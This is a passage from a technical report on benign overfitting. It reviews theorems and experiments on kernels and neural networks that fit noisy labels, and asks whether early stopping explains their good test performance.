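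These two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because the eigenvalues must decay slowly enough to leave many weak directions while their sum stays small. With infinitely many dimensions and a spectrum that does not depend on n, only a narrow range of spectra satisfies both, such as $1/(k\log^{\beta}k)$ with β > 1. Many more do if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. For instance, Bartlett and colleagues added a small constant to each of p exponentially decaying eigenvalues. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. They regard this as the more typical way for benign overfitting to arise.

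For the ReLU NTK in a fixed number of dimensions, $r_k$ is about $dk$, so $k^*/n$ stays near $b/d$ as $n$ grows. This estimate agrees with the excess risk of order $\sigma^2/d$ in the previous section. It is only a heuristic, because the theorem assumes the features are independent after a rotation, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that NTK features are not.

Whether overfitting is benign also depends on which interpolating solution the optimiser finds. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, can favour the solution with the smallest $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir proved that overfitting can still be benign for this norm and for every $\ell_p$ norm with p > 1, under broadly similar conditions. The conditions become stricter as p approaches 1. For p = 1.5, the number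 of weak directions must greatly exceed $n^{1.5}$, which is about 32,000 for 1,000 examples. For p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the absolute weights, overfitting may not be benign. If the input coordinates are scaled coin flips, the excess risk can grow like $\sigma^2\log n$, although earlier papers had proved that overfitting is benign for this norm with Gaussian inputs.

### Kernels in high dimension

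Some kernels have a built-in ridge penalty even without weak features added to the data. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2018) studied kernels of the form $h(\langle x, x'\rangle/d)$, where h is a smooth, curved function and the dimension d grows in proportion to n.

For two different inputs, $\langle x, x'\rangle/d$ is close to zero, where h is almost a straight line. For an input paired with itself, it is close to τ, the average variance of a coordinate, where h has curved away from that line. Apart from a constant, the kernel matrix is therefore close to the matrix of a linear kernel plus γ times the identity, where

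$$\gamma = h(\tau) - h(0) - h'(0)\,\tau.$$

For $h(t) = e^{2t}$ and τ = 0.1, γ is 0.021. A linear kernel has no curvature, so its γ is zero and it lacks this protection.

Let ρ be γ divided by the slope $h'(0)$. When d is larger than n, the bound on the error from noise is of order $\sigma^2 n/(d\rho)$. For the exponential kernel, the bound on the error from signal that the model misses is of order $\sqrt{\rho}$, if the target's RKHS norm stays bounded. If ρ is $(n/d)^{2/3}$, both bounds shrink slowly, like $(n/d)^{1/3}$. With a thousand times as many dimensions as examples, they are still of order 0.1.

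The result also requires the variances of the inputs to decay at a suitable rate across directions. Liang and Rakhlin calculated the bounds for 100 examples in 2,000 dimensions with three rates of decay. Going from the fastest decay to the slowest reduced the noise bound from 0.71 to 0.016 but raised the bound on missed signal from 0.08 to 1.6. If the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, an interpolating model predicts poorly. The target must be simple too, because a kernel that is nearly linear on the data can learn little beyond the linear part of a target, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed for inputs on a sphere.

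Liang and Rakhlin also tested kernel regression on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they trained a Gaussian kernel on about 10,000 images to tell the two digits apart. Ridgeless regression had a lower test error on every pair than regression with either of two ridge penalties. When they used a finer grid of nine values, ridgeless regression was still best on all pairs but one. However, they used the original labels, which contain few errors. The experiment shows that kernel regression may need no regularisation when the labels are clean, but not that interpolating many wrong labels would be harmless.

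### Spikes in a fixed number of dimensions

Benign overfitting is also possible in a fixed number of dimensions, even in one, with a method designed for it. The oldest example is a local average. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,K\big((x - x_i)/h\big)}{\sum_i K\big((x - x_i)/h\big)},$$

where K sets how much weight a training example gets at each distance, and h is the radius of the neighbourhood. Suppose that $K(u) = \|u\|^{-a}$ within distance 1 and zero beyond it. As x approaches a training input, the weight of that example grows without limit, so the prediction there equals its label. Shepard had used weights of this kind in 1968 to reconstruct smooth surfaces, as *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) recounts, and Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998 that a version of the method is consistent.

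Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, proved that a weighted local average can fit noisy labels exactly and still achieve the minimax rate. It averages the labels of training points within radius $h$ of the input, weighting each by its distance from the input raised to the power $-a$. Their theorem holds in any fixed dimension $d$ if $0 < a < d/2$ and the input density stays between two positive constants. For Lipschitz targets and $n$ training points, choosing $h = n^{-1/(2+d)}$ gives an excess risk at most of order $n^{-2/(2+d)}$.

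With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over a unit square, h is 0.1, and about 314 training examples lie within this distance of a typical new input. If a is 1/2, the variance from noise is about $0.0036\sigma^2$. A plain average of the same 314 labels, which does not interpolate, has a variance of $0.0032\sigma^2$. Fitting every label exactly increases the variance by only an eighth, because a new input rarely lands close enough to any one example for its weight to dominate. The radius h controls how much the method smooths, and the training error is zero for any h.

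The word "kernel" has a different meaning here than in the rest of the report. This method averages labels directly, while kernel regression solves for the coefficients that give the function of smallest norm. Belkin and colleagues left open whether over-parameterised networks behave similarly.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues moved the idea into kernel regression in *Mind the spikes*. They add a very narrow kernel, multiplied by a small number ρ, to an ordinary smooth one:

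$$k(x,x') = k_{\text{smooth}}(x,x') + \rho\,k_{\text{narrow}}(x,x').$$

If the second kernel is narrower than the gaps between training inputs, it is almost zero for any two of them, so it adds ρ times the identity to the kernel matrix. As with the weak features in the linear example, ridgeless regression with the combined kernel behaves like ridge regression with the smooth kernel, plus a spike at each training input that fits the remaining error.

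Haas and colleagues proved that this method is consistent in a fixed dimension if ρ shrinks slowly enough as n grows and the spikes narrow fast enough. With suitable choices, it reaches the minimax rate up to a factor of $\log^2 n$. For 1,000 points in two dimensions, the theorem allows a spike width of at most about 0.00006, roughly 500 times smaller than the typical distance between neighbours. Such narrow spikes make the fitted function too steep for the lower bounds of the previous section to apply.

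A wide network can have such a kernel if one changes its activation function. The narrow kernel corresponds approximately to a small, fast sine wave added to the ReLU. In their network experiment, Haas and colleagues used

$$\text{ReLU}(z) + 0.014\,\sin(100z + \pi/4).$$

In one experiment, two-layer networks with 20,000 neurons were trained on 15 noisy points on a circle. The plain ReLU network fitted every point but predicted poorly, because its curve was too smooth between them. A network with a sine wave added to its activation function also fitted every point, but its test error was nearly optimal. Removing the sine wave after training, while keeping the weights, left a function close to the true signal.

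A network in the kernel regime can therefore train to the end and still overfit benignly, so the second premise of the early-stopping explanation holds only for some kernels. It does hold for the ReLU networks that the explanation concerns, since practitioners don't add ripples to their activation functions. The network experiment is also very small, and the consistency proof covers only the kernel method.

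### Theorems for neural networks

Several theorems, under very different assumptions, show benign overfitting in networks with more familiar activations. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) and *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) study two-layer networks on high-dimensional data. *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies deeper networks. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan) studies data with a fixed number of dimensions.

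| Result | Dimension | Noise | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | At least of order $n^2\log n$ | A small constant share of flipped labels | Two clusters with well-separated centres |
| Cao and colleagues | Much larger than n | In the inputs only; every label is correct | A signal in each input that identifies its class |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed or growing | Any share of flipped labels below one half | Two clusters; on average, the NTK is larger within a class than between classes |
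| Park and colleagues | Fixed, at least 2 | Any noise, if the labels are bounded | None, since the task is regression |

Frei and colleagues give the clearest example of benign overfitting without early stopping. They train a network by gradient descent on the logistic loss until it fits all the labels, including the flipped ones, and its test error still approaches the noise rate. The network does not have to be wide or stay near its starting weights, so the result doesn't depend on the kernel regime either.

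Whether a network can fit noisy labels and still predict well depends on the input dimension, d. When d is large enough, any two inputs are nearly orthogonal after subtracting their class centres. The network can then fit a wrong label by moving its weights along that one input, which hardly changes its output on others. All the examples share the direction between the two class centres, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns along it. With n training examples, an input's inner product with itself is of order d, while its inner products with the other n − 1 inputs could add up to about $n\sqrt{d}$. For the first to dominate, d must be larger than $n^2$. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, d would have to exceed 2.5 billion, but CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 coordinates.

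Cao and colleagues study data in which each input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector whose sign indicates the class, and the other contains random noise. A network can fit the training set by learning the signal or by memorising the noise patches. They found that the trained network has a small test loss above a sharp threshold, which depends on the number of examples and the strength of the signal, while below it the test loss stays above a constant. All the labels are correct, so this is not benign overfitting in the sense used in this report, which requires fitting noisy labels.

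Karhadkar and colleagues observe that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the input dimension to be well above the number of examples.

Zhu and colleagues avoid that requirement for classification with deep ReLU networks. They show that after n steps of stochastic gradient descent, each on one example, the test error is at most the noise rate plus a term that shrinks quickly as n grows. They use a separate argument to show that a wide enough network can reach an arbitrarily small training loss.

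The first result doesn't establish that the network has fitted the wrong labels by step n, and a network that hasn't would in effect have stopped early. This gap matters because a network that fits the wrong labels may not predict well. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, a wide ReLU network that had fitted every label had an error of 18% when the noise rate was 10%. Zhu and colleagues also present a regression theorem as evidence of benign overfitting, but its upper bound levels off at order $\sigma^2$, which is compatible with tempered overfitting.

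Park and colleagues prove benign overfitting in a fixed dimension for a two-layer network with the ordinary ReLU and inputs uniform on a sphere. They change the starting weights rather than the activation function. A few neurons start with Gaussian weights and respond to large regions of the sphere. The others respond at first only to tiny caps around random centres, and these caps shrink as n grows.

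In the kernel regime, the broad neurons produce the smooth kernel and the local neurons produce the spikes, much as in *Mind the spikes*. From some point in training onward, the training loss and the excess risk both stay small, and both go to zero as the number of examples n grows. The network also converges to an exact fit, whose excess risk goes to zero as n grows. In a simulation of the corresponding kernel in three dimensions, the average excess risk late in training fell from $0.143\sigma^2$ with 250 examples to $0.0055\sigma^2$ with 4,000.

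This proves that a ReLU network in the kernel regime can overfit benignly without many dimensions, separated classes or early stopping. But nobody would initialize a network this way in practice. With 1,000 examples in three dimensions, the simulation's settings would make only about one neuron in four billion broad. Training time grows roughly as $n^3$, and for one choice of settings the proof uses a width that grows at least as fast as $n^8$. Park and colleagues leave open whether a network whose starting weights do not depend on $n$ could develop such local features during training.

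*Deep lifts* (2026) studies whether networks that fit their data can predict well without gradient descent, "even with the dumbest optimizer". In its regression result, an adversary changes some of the training labels by a bounded amount. If the share of changed labels goes to zero as n grows, so does the error. If the share stays constant, the guarantee allows the error to level off above zero, as in tempered overfitting.

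### Strong and soft inductive biases

If harmless interpolation requires many weak directions, a model well suited to its task may tolerate noise less well. Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* by analysing convolutional kernels in high dimension. A model's inductive bias is its preference for functions with a particular structure, and in these kernels the filter size determines how strong that preference is. A small filter combines only a few neighbouring coordinates at a time, so it strongly favours functions built from local patterns.

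When the target has that structure, a small filter makes the signal easier to learn but makes fitting the noise exactly harmful. With a large filter, fitting the noise is harmless and can even be necessary for the best predictions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová likewise found kernels that gain nothing from early stopping. In terms of effective ranks, a plausible reason is that a strong bias, such as a small filter, leaves fewer weak directions over which to spread the noise.

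Aerni and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks when they varied the filter size or how far the network ignored rotations of the image. This gives the early-stopping explanation some support for convolutional networks, which have a strong bias towards local patterns and were among the networks that made benign overfitting famous. If such a network predicts well after training on noisy labels, it is less likely that weak directions absorbed the noise harmlessly, and more likely that stopping early would have improved its predictions.

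*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) attributes benign overfitting to soft inductive biases, which favor simpler functions without ruling any out. A hard bias excludes some functions entirely, as a straight-line model excludes curves. For example, a very high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the degree of its term will fit a simple trend with a simple curve, but can still fit pure noise. Minimum-norm regression has a soft bias because a component of a given size in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ adds to the squared norm in proportion to $1/\lambda_j$.

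This is a good explanation of Zhang and colleagues' finding that the same network can learn real labels and memorise random ones. It explains less about a single training set that contains both signal and noise. Ridgeless regression with the ReLU NTK is also biased toward smooth functions, but in fixed dimension its excess risk does not vanish at any useful rate. A soft bias toward simplicity makes benign overfitting possible, but whether it occurs depends on how strongly the bias penalises the more complex directions relative to one another and on how many such directions there are.

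## Were the experiments reported as benign overfitting in effect stopped early?

Some of the experiments probably were stopped early, in the sense that training ended while the loss was still above zero. But this does little to explain why the models predicted well. In the tests that support the early-stopping explanation, stopping at that point seems to be close to optimal only when the labels are clean, and then there is almost no noise to avoid fitting. Kernel machines trained to essentially zero loss on real data also predicted about as well as the same machines did when stopped earlier.

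### Three stopping times

Lai and colleagues distinguish three times to stop training a classifier. The best time, $t_{\text{opt}}$, is the one given by their theorem on early stopping. At $t_{\text{label}}$, the network classifies nearly every training example as labelled. At $t_{\text{loss}}$, the training loss is close to zero. In their view, most experiments on benign overfitting stopped at $t_{\text{label}}$, and the experimenters described the result as a complete fit.

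To separate $t_{\text{label}}$ from $t_{\text{loss}}$, one experiment used a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, trained on four points with inputs 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. Under both squared loss and cross-entropy, the network classified all four points correctly long before its loss approached zero.

The NTK formula from the second section gives approximate numbers for an infinitely wide version of this network with squared loss. An output above 0.5 counts as class 1.

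| Time t | Output at 0 (label 0) | Output at 1/3 (label 1) | Output at 2/3 (label 0) | Output at 1 (label 1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 113 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.005 |

At t = 12 the network classifies every point correctly, but the two middle outputs have only just reached the correct side of 0.5. The loss takes more than nine times as long to fall to 1% of its starting value, because the network learns the alternation between neighbouring labels about 200 times more slowly than their overall level.

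The distinction is real, but it is harder to establish when past experimenters stopped training. Lai and colleagues cite the random-label experiments as their example. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the test error on corrupted labels "after convergence", and neither that phrase nor their loose use of "zero loss" specifies how small the loss was.

A learning-rate schedule can also act as early stopping, even if nobody ends the run early. In their own test on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues cut the learning rate by 5% after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The rates of all epochs, however many there are, then add up to no more than 20 times the first one. Even an endless run therefore covers no more training time, in the sense of gradient flow, than 20 epochs at the initial rate.

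Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained two-layer networks on 2,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and recorded the test error under several stopping rules, including early stopping on a validation set. They relabelled the images to match the predictions of a small network, so that the task was learnable, and then changed 5% of the labels at random. The test error kept falling as they enlarged the network beyond the size needed for zero training error. This is evidence that larger networks tolerated a little noise, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of longer training.

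### The signal-strength hypothesis

Lai and colleagues propose that $t_{\text{label}}$ is near $t_{\text{opt}}$ when the signal in the data is strong, so a network stopped at $t_{\text{label}}$ predicts well. When the signal is weak, $t_{\text{label}}$ is near $t_{\text{loss}}$, and the network predicts poorly. They don't give a formula for signal strength, but in their tests they weaken the signal by corrupting more labels.

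The first test used 100 random points in a three-dimensional cube divided into eight equal sub-cubes. Each point's label, from 0 to 7, identifies the sub-cube that contains it. With probability p, a label was replaced by one drawn at random from all eight, so p = 0.3 makes about 26% of the labels wrong and p = 0.6 about 53%. A two-layer network with 10,000 neurons was trained on these points, using squared loss and then cross-entropy, and tested on 1,000 new points. With clean labels, $t_{\text{label}}$ and $t_{\text{opt}}$ were nearly equal, as were the test accuracies at those times. The gap between the times grew as p rose to 0.3 and 0.6.

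They then trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the same three values of p, using cross-entropy. The time gap again grew with the share of corrupted labels.

*Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* repeated both tests in more detail. The synthetic data were 500 points on a sphere, again with eight classes, and p ranged from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. The residual network had five layers of width 1,000 and was tested on 10,000 points with corrupted labels. Over ten repetitions with each loss, the average gap between $t_{\text{opt}}$ and $t_{\text{label}}$ increased with p. The gap also increased with p for an eight-layer convolutional residual network on CIFAR-10.

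These results are good evidence that fitting corrupted labels takes a network further past its best point. They are weaker evidence for the early-stopping explanation, because they measure only the gap between $t_{\text{opt}}$ and $t_{\text{label}}$. That explanation also requires predictions to become much worse between $t_{\text{label}}$ and $t_{\text{loss}}$. If they do not, stopping at $t_{\text{label}}$ is not the reason the overfitting was benign.

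### How long kernel regression takes to fit wrong labels

For kernel regression, a rough calculation shows why $t_{\text{label}}$ comes so late when labels are noisy. In the earlier example, labels are +1 or −1 and one in ten is wrong, so the best predictor outputs +0.8 or −0.8 and the noise variance is 0.36. To classify a mislabelled example according to its label, the model must move its output there by at least 0.8. It must do this at a tenth of the training points, so the fitted noise has a mean square of at least 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, which is 18% of the noise variance.

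If the eigenvalues are $j^{-2}$, as in the earlier derivation of the best stopping time, kernel regression has fitted about $\sqrt{t}/n$ of the noise by time $t$. It therefore reaches 18% of the noise at about $t = 0.03\,n^2$. With 1,000 examples, that is roughly 30,000, while the best stopping time was about 50.

The factor $n^2$ matters because training for a fixed multiple of $n^2$ leaves a fixed share of the noise in the predictions, as the section on exact fits explained. Li, Zhang and colleagues review a theorem that puts the same boundary at $n^\beta$ for any kernel whose eigenvalues fall like $j^{-\beta}$. A model that trains until it has fitted a fixed share of wrong labels reaches this boundary, so noise stays in its predictions. This agrees with the second half of the signal-strength hypothesis, since $t_{\text{label}}$ then grows nearly as fast as $t_{\text{loss}}$. Stopping at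 $t_{\text{label}}$ therefore can't make the overfitting benign for this kernel.

Stopping there could still reduce the test error. In one dimension, a fully trained wide ReLU network joins the training points by straight lines and has a test error of 18% in this example. If training instead stopped when the prediction at each wrongly labelled point had only just flipped to match its label, the line from that point to a correctly labelled neighbour would cross zero right beside the wrong point instead of halfway along. The test error would then be about 11%, close to the Bayes risk of 10%. This is the best case for implicit early stopping. In practice, the last example to be fitted determines $t_{\text{label}}$, and by then the network has fitted most of the other wrong labels more closely.

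### Clean labels and cross-entropy

With clean labels, $t_{\text{label}}$ may well be close to $t_{\text{opt}}$, but this does not test the explanation. In the theorem about fully trained networks, the lower bound on the excess risk depends on the noise variance and is zero without noise. Straight-line interpolation of noiseless data improves steadily as the points get closer together. A network trained to zero loss on the uncorrupted cube data should therefore also predict well, except near the borders between sub-cubes. Also, if test accuracy stays flat late in training, the exact time of its peak means little.

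Lai and colleagues describe the clean case as benign overfitting and conclude that, when the signal is weak, benign overfitting "can not hold anymore". But benign overfitting, as defined in this report, requires noisy labels. Their hypothesis therefore explains the clean case, which was never puzzling, and implies that benign overfitting does not occur. That may be correct for some networks, but testing it requires measuring how much noise harms them.

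Cross-entropy makes the claim of early stopping harder to test. Because this loss never reaches zero, the residual-network paper suggests treating $t_{\text{loss}}$ as infinite. Every finite run then stops early by definition, so no experiment with cross-entropy could count against the explanation. It is also unclear what it would mean for $t_{\text{label}}$ to be near an infinite $t_{\text{loss}}$.

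The size of the cross-entropy loss also doesn't show how much noise remains to be fitted. If a two-class network gives each training label a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.51. Multiplying its logits by 20 reduces the loss to 0.0003 without changing the class it predicts for any input. A network can therefore greatly lower its cross-entropy just by becoming more confident. Squared loss doesn't have this problem, because outputs that overshoot their labels raise it.

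A more informative experiment for classifiers trained with cross-entropy is to keep training long after they fit every label and see whether test accuracy falls. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did this on CIFAR-10 and found little or no fall in larger, deeper networks, as the next section describes.

### Kernel machines with zero training loss

The strongest evidence against implicit early stopping comes from kernel machines, which can fit their labels exactly. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) called a classifier "overfitted" if its classification error on the training set was zero and "interpolated" if its squared loss was also close to zero. Lai and colleagues say experimenters may have overlooked this distinction, yet list this paper among the experiments to be explained.

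Belkin, Ma and Mandal trained kernel machines with Gaussian and Laplace kernels on six real datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (images of house numbers), TIMIT and HINT-S (speech recordings), and 20 Newsgroups (online posts). They trained each machine for up to 20 epochs and separately solved for the exact interpolating function. The table gives test errors for the Laplace kernel without added label noise.

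| Dataset | Test error when all training labels were first correct | Lowest test error during training | Test error of the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.61% | 1.57% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.98% | 48.79% | 48.75% |
| SVHN (20,000 examples) | 24.27% | 23.47% | 23.54% |
| TIMIT (50,000 examples) | 36.95% | 36.50% | 36.51% |
| HINT-S (20,000 examples) | 12.68% | 12.67% | 12.65% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 34.20% (0.01% of labels still wrong) | 34.20% | 33.95% |

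They measured the error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 epochs, so the first column only approximates the error at $t_{\text{label}}$. The exact solutions had squared training errors below $2 \times 10^{-8}$, yet on every dataset they did at least as well as the models in the first column. Stopping at the best epoch would have improved on the exact solution by at most 0.07 percentage points.

Early stopping helped the Gaussian kernel somewhat more. The gain was 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on 20 Newsgroups, but at most 0.6 points on the other four datasets.

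Some of these datasets have few wrong labels, so the clean-label objection applies here too. TIMIT is a partial exception, because speech sounds are hard to tell apart and even the best systems of the time had error rates above 30%. To address this objection, Belkin, Ma and Mandal added label noise to MNIST, TIMIT and two synthetic datasets, corrupting up to 80% of the labels in MNIST and one of the synthetic sets. They compared classifiers stopped at zero classification error with exact solutions and found very little difference at any noise level. Both stayed close to the Bayes risk.

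The second synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates, and only the first is informative. Its two classes overlap so much that the best possible classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. The interpolating Gaussian kernel stayed within five percentage points of the best possible error, even with added noise.

For MNIST with 10% corrupted labels, the published numbers are detailed enough to estimate how much the noise harmed accuracy. One in ten corrupted labels is still correct by chance, so 9% of labels are wrong. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), which presents the same results, explains that the test labels carry the same noise. A classifier that gets the true digit wrong with probability e therefore disagrees with the test labels with probability 0.09 + 0.9e. The Laplace kernel trained on 15,000 images had a test error of 11.41%, which makes e about 2.7%. Its error without added noise was 2.39%,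 so the noise raised its error on the true digits by about 0.3 points.

| Training images | Extra error from noise, Laplace kernel | Extra error, Gaussian kernel | Extra error, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points | 7.6 points |
| 1,500 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 7,500 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 15,000 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

All three methods fit every wrong label. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise into its predictions at every sample size, as expected of a tempered method. The Laplace kernel's extra error is much smaller and falls towards zero as the training set grows. If the test used the standard 10,000 MNIST images, a difference of 0.3 points could be due to chance. The kernel's results are therefore consistent with either benign overfitting or tempered overfitting in which the extra error levels off slightly above zero, but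 they rule out serious damage from an exact fit at this noise level.

Training time was also a poor guide to test error. On MNIST, the Laplace kernel took 4 epochs to fit the original labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian kernel took 20 and 873. But the two kernels had similar test errors in most experiments, including those with added noise. Belkin, Ma and Mandal concluded that good prediction did not depend on the details of optimisation.

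They also proved a result that covers classifiers stopped at $t_{\text{label}}$. If the labels are noisy, any function that classifies every training example as labelled, with a fixed margin on a fixed share of them, has a norm of at least $Ae^{Bn^{1/d}}$ in the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel, where A and B are positive constants. This holds for any training method. Standard guarantees get worse as the norm grows, so they are not useful for such a classifier, whether or not its loss has reached zero. In one synthetic experiment, adding 1% label noise made the norm more than ten times larger while the test error stayed at the Bayes level.

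In the experiments with added noise, Belkin, Ma and Mandal compared $t_{\text{label}}$ with a complete fit but did not report the best test error earlier in training, so early stopping may have helped on the noisy data. But it can't have helped much on MNIST with 10% noise and the Laplace kernel, unless it would also have improved predictions on clean labels.

### Later evidence

The theorems in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* and similar papers do not contradict these experiments, because the theorems keep the dimension fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity. MNIST images are high-dimensional, with 784 pixels each. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), an overview of over-parameterised learning, also identifies dimension as the key factor. It describes several kernels as tempered when the dimension is constant, but says that the Gaussian kernel interpolates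 harmfully even on high-dimensional data.

That last statement is too broad. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions*, studied kernels on a sphere when n grows like $d^\gamma$. A Gaussian kernel of fixed width is one of the kernels they cover, and they say that the proof extends easily to the NTK. If l is the whole-number part of γ, the noise adds an excess risk of order

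$$\sigma^2\left(d^{\,l-\gamma} + d^{\,\gamma-l-1}\right).$$

This goes to zero unless γ is a whole number. At γ = 1.5, it is of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt{d}$. With d = 784, that is about $0.036\sigma^2$ at about 22,000 examples, ignoring constants. Lin, an author of both papers on implicit early stopping, helped propose the explanation and has since shown that kernel regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still approach the best possible predictor.

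Early stopping still has a role in this setting, because limiting the fit can improve the error rate even when overfitting is benign. If the target belongs to the RKHS and γ is 1.5, the exact fit has an error of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, while results reviewed by Li, Zhang and colleagues give order $1/d$ for a well-chosen ridge penalty. For rougher targets, overfitting is also benign, but the exact fit can achieve the minimax rate, so limiting the fit would not improve it.

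In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) tested kernel regression on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the NTKs of convolutional networks. With the original labels, it predicted best when its training error was close to zero. According to their theory, near-optimal predictions on tasks like these require a training error much smaller than the test error, so stopping well short of a full fit would make predictions worse. When they added label noise, however, kernel regression predicted best with some training error remaining. These results support the usual argument for early stopping on noisy data, but suggest that the good results on the original labels did not depend on it.

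## What happens when deep networks are trained past the point of fitting noisy labels?

Deep networks usually predict worse after fitting wrong labels than they did earlier in training, though still far better than chance. The added error on new data is often about equal to the fraction of training labels that were wrong. But in October 2026 Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reported that large convolutional networks fitted every random label with almost no loss of accuracy. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments put the noise in different places and compared the networks with different baselines.

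### Networks that copy the noise

Mallinar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether overfitting in deep networks is benign, because they repeated it with increasingly large training sets. They trained wide residual networks on two-class versions of CIFAR-10 (animals or vehicles) and SVHN (the digits zero or one). They gave a share p of the training images the wrong label, trained the networks until they fitted these labels, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images.

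As the training set grew, this error levelled off at a value that rose with p. If the overfitting were benign, the error would have approached zero for any p below one half. Across the classification experiments, the error seemed to rise roughly one for one with p, so having 10% of the labels wrong adds about 10 percentage points of error, however much data there is. A network with no other errors would then disagree with the clerk from the first section on 18% of new photographs, the same rate as the nearest-neighbour rule.

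On SVHN, Mallinar and colleagues also stopped the same kind of network early, at an epoch chosen by cross-validation. Its error then approached zero as the training set grew, even with many wrong labels. The same design was therefore close to benign on this task when stopped early, but tempered when training continued. This is the best evidence from deep networks for the second premise of the early-stopping explanation, that stopping at the right time protects against noise and fitting the noise does harm.

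A smaller experiment shows when fitting noise starts to raise the test error. The network had four layers of about 500 neurons, and every target was 1 plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The best prediction is therefore 1 everywhere, which gives a mean squared error of 1. Early in training, the test error came close to that optimum. It began to rise at about the time the training error fell below 1, which the network could achieve only by fitting noise. The test error then levelled off above the optimum, and more examples did not keep lowering it. The discrepancy principle, which stops training once the training error matches the noise level, would have stopped this network at nearly the right moment.

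Mallinar and colleagues also tested a fully connected network on a classification task in which every correct label was the same. They trained it on up to 360,000 examples until its squared loss was at most 0.0001. Even slight label noise kept it from learning to give that label for every input. In October 2026, *Deep lifts* still cited this work as evidence that interpolating networks typically overfit in a tempered way.

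Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, had already examined which mistakes such networks make. They labelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, but mislabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. A wide residual network trained to zero error on these labels then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its answers on other animals hardly changed. The network had learned to distinguish cats from other animals even though no label identified them as cats.

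Because 70% of cats were labelled as animals, the optimal classifier would label every cat an animal. The network instead behaved as if it drew at random from the labels cats had received. In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled each image in one CIFAR-10 class as a second class with probability p. An optimal classifier would switch from the first label to the second when p passed one half, but the share of new images from the first class that the network gave the second label rose roughly in line with p.

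Another experiment tracked a network's mistakes during training, using a more complicated pattern of wrong labels. Early in training, the network had fitted little of the noise and made few of the same mistakes on test images. As it fitted more of the noise, the same mistakes appeared on test images at nearly the same rate. A vote among several separately trained networks came much closer to the optimal classifier. This suggests that each network misclassifies a somewhat different set of images, so the mistakes partly cancel.

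These results count against Lai and colleagues' view that most past experimenters had in effect stopped early, at zero classification error. Nakkiran and Bansal trained their networks to that point, and the networks had already copied the noise.

Test accuracy can start to fall even before a network has fitted the corrupted labels, as it did in Lai and colleagues' AlexNet runs on CIFAR-10.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave every MNIST training image a wrong label. The test accuracy of their fully connected network fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had in effect learned to avoid the true class, so its predictions still carried information about that class.

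### Test error that falls a second time

The harm from fitting noisy labels is sometimes partly temporary. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises while the network fits the noise, and then falls again as training continues. An experimenter who stopped training at the peak would overestimate the lasting harm.

When test error rises during training and then falls again, it does not always drop below its first minimum. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports tests of residual networks of several widths with up to 10% random labels, averaged over ten runs. Without added noise, the test error fell throughout training at every width. With 2.5% to 5% random labels, the wider networks went through a double descent and had their lowest error at the end. With 10%, the first minimum was lower, so stopping early gave the better network.

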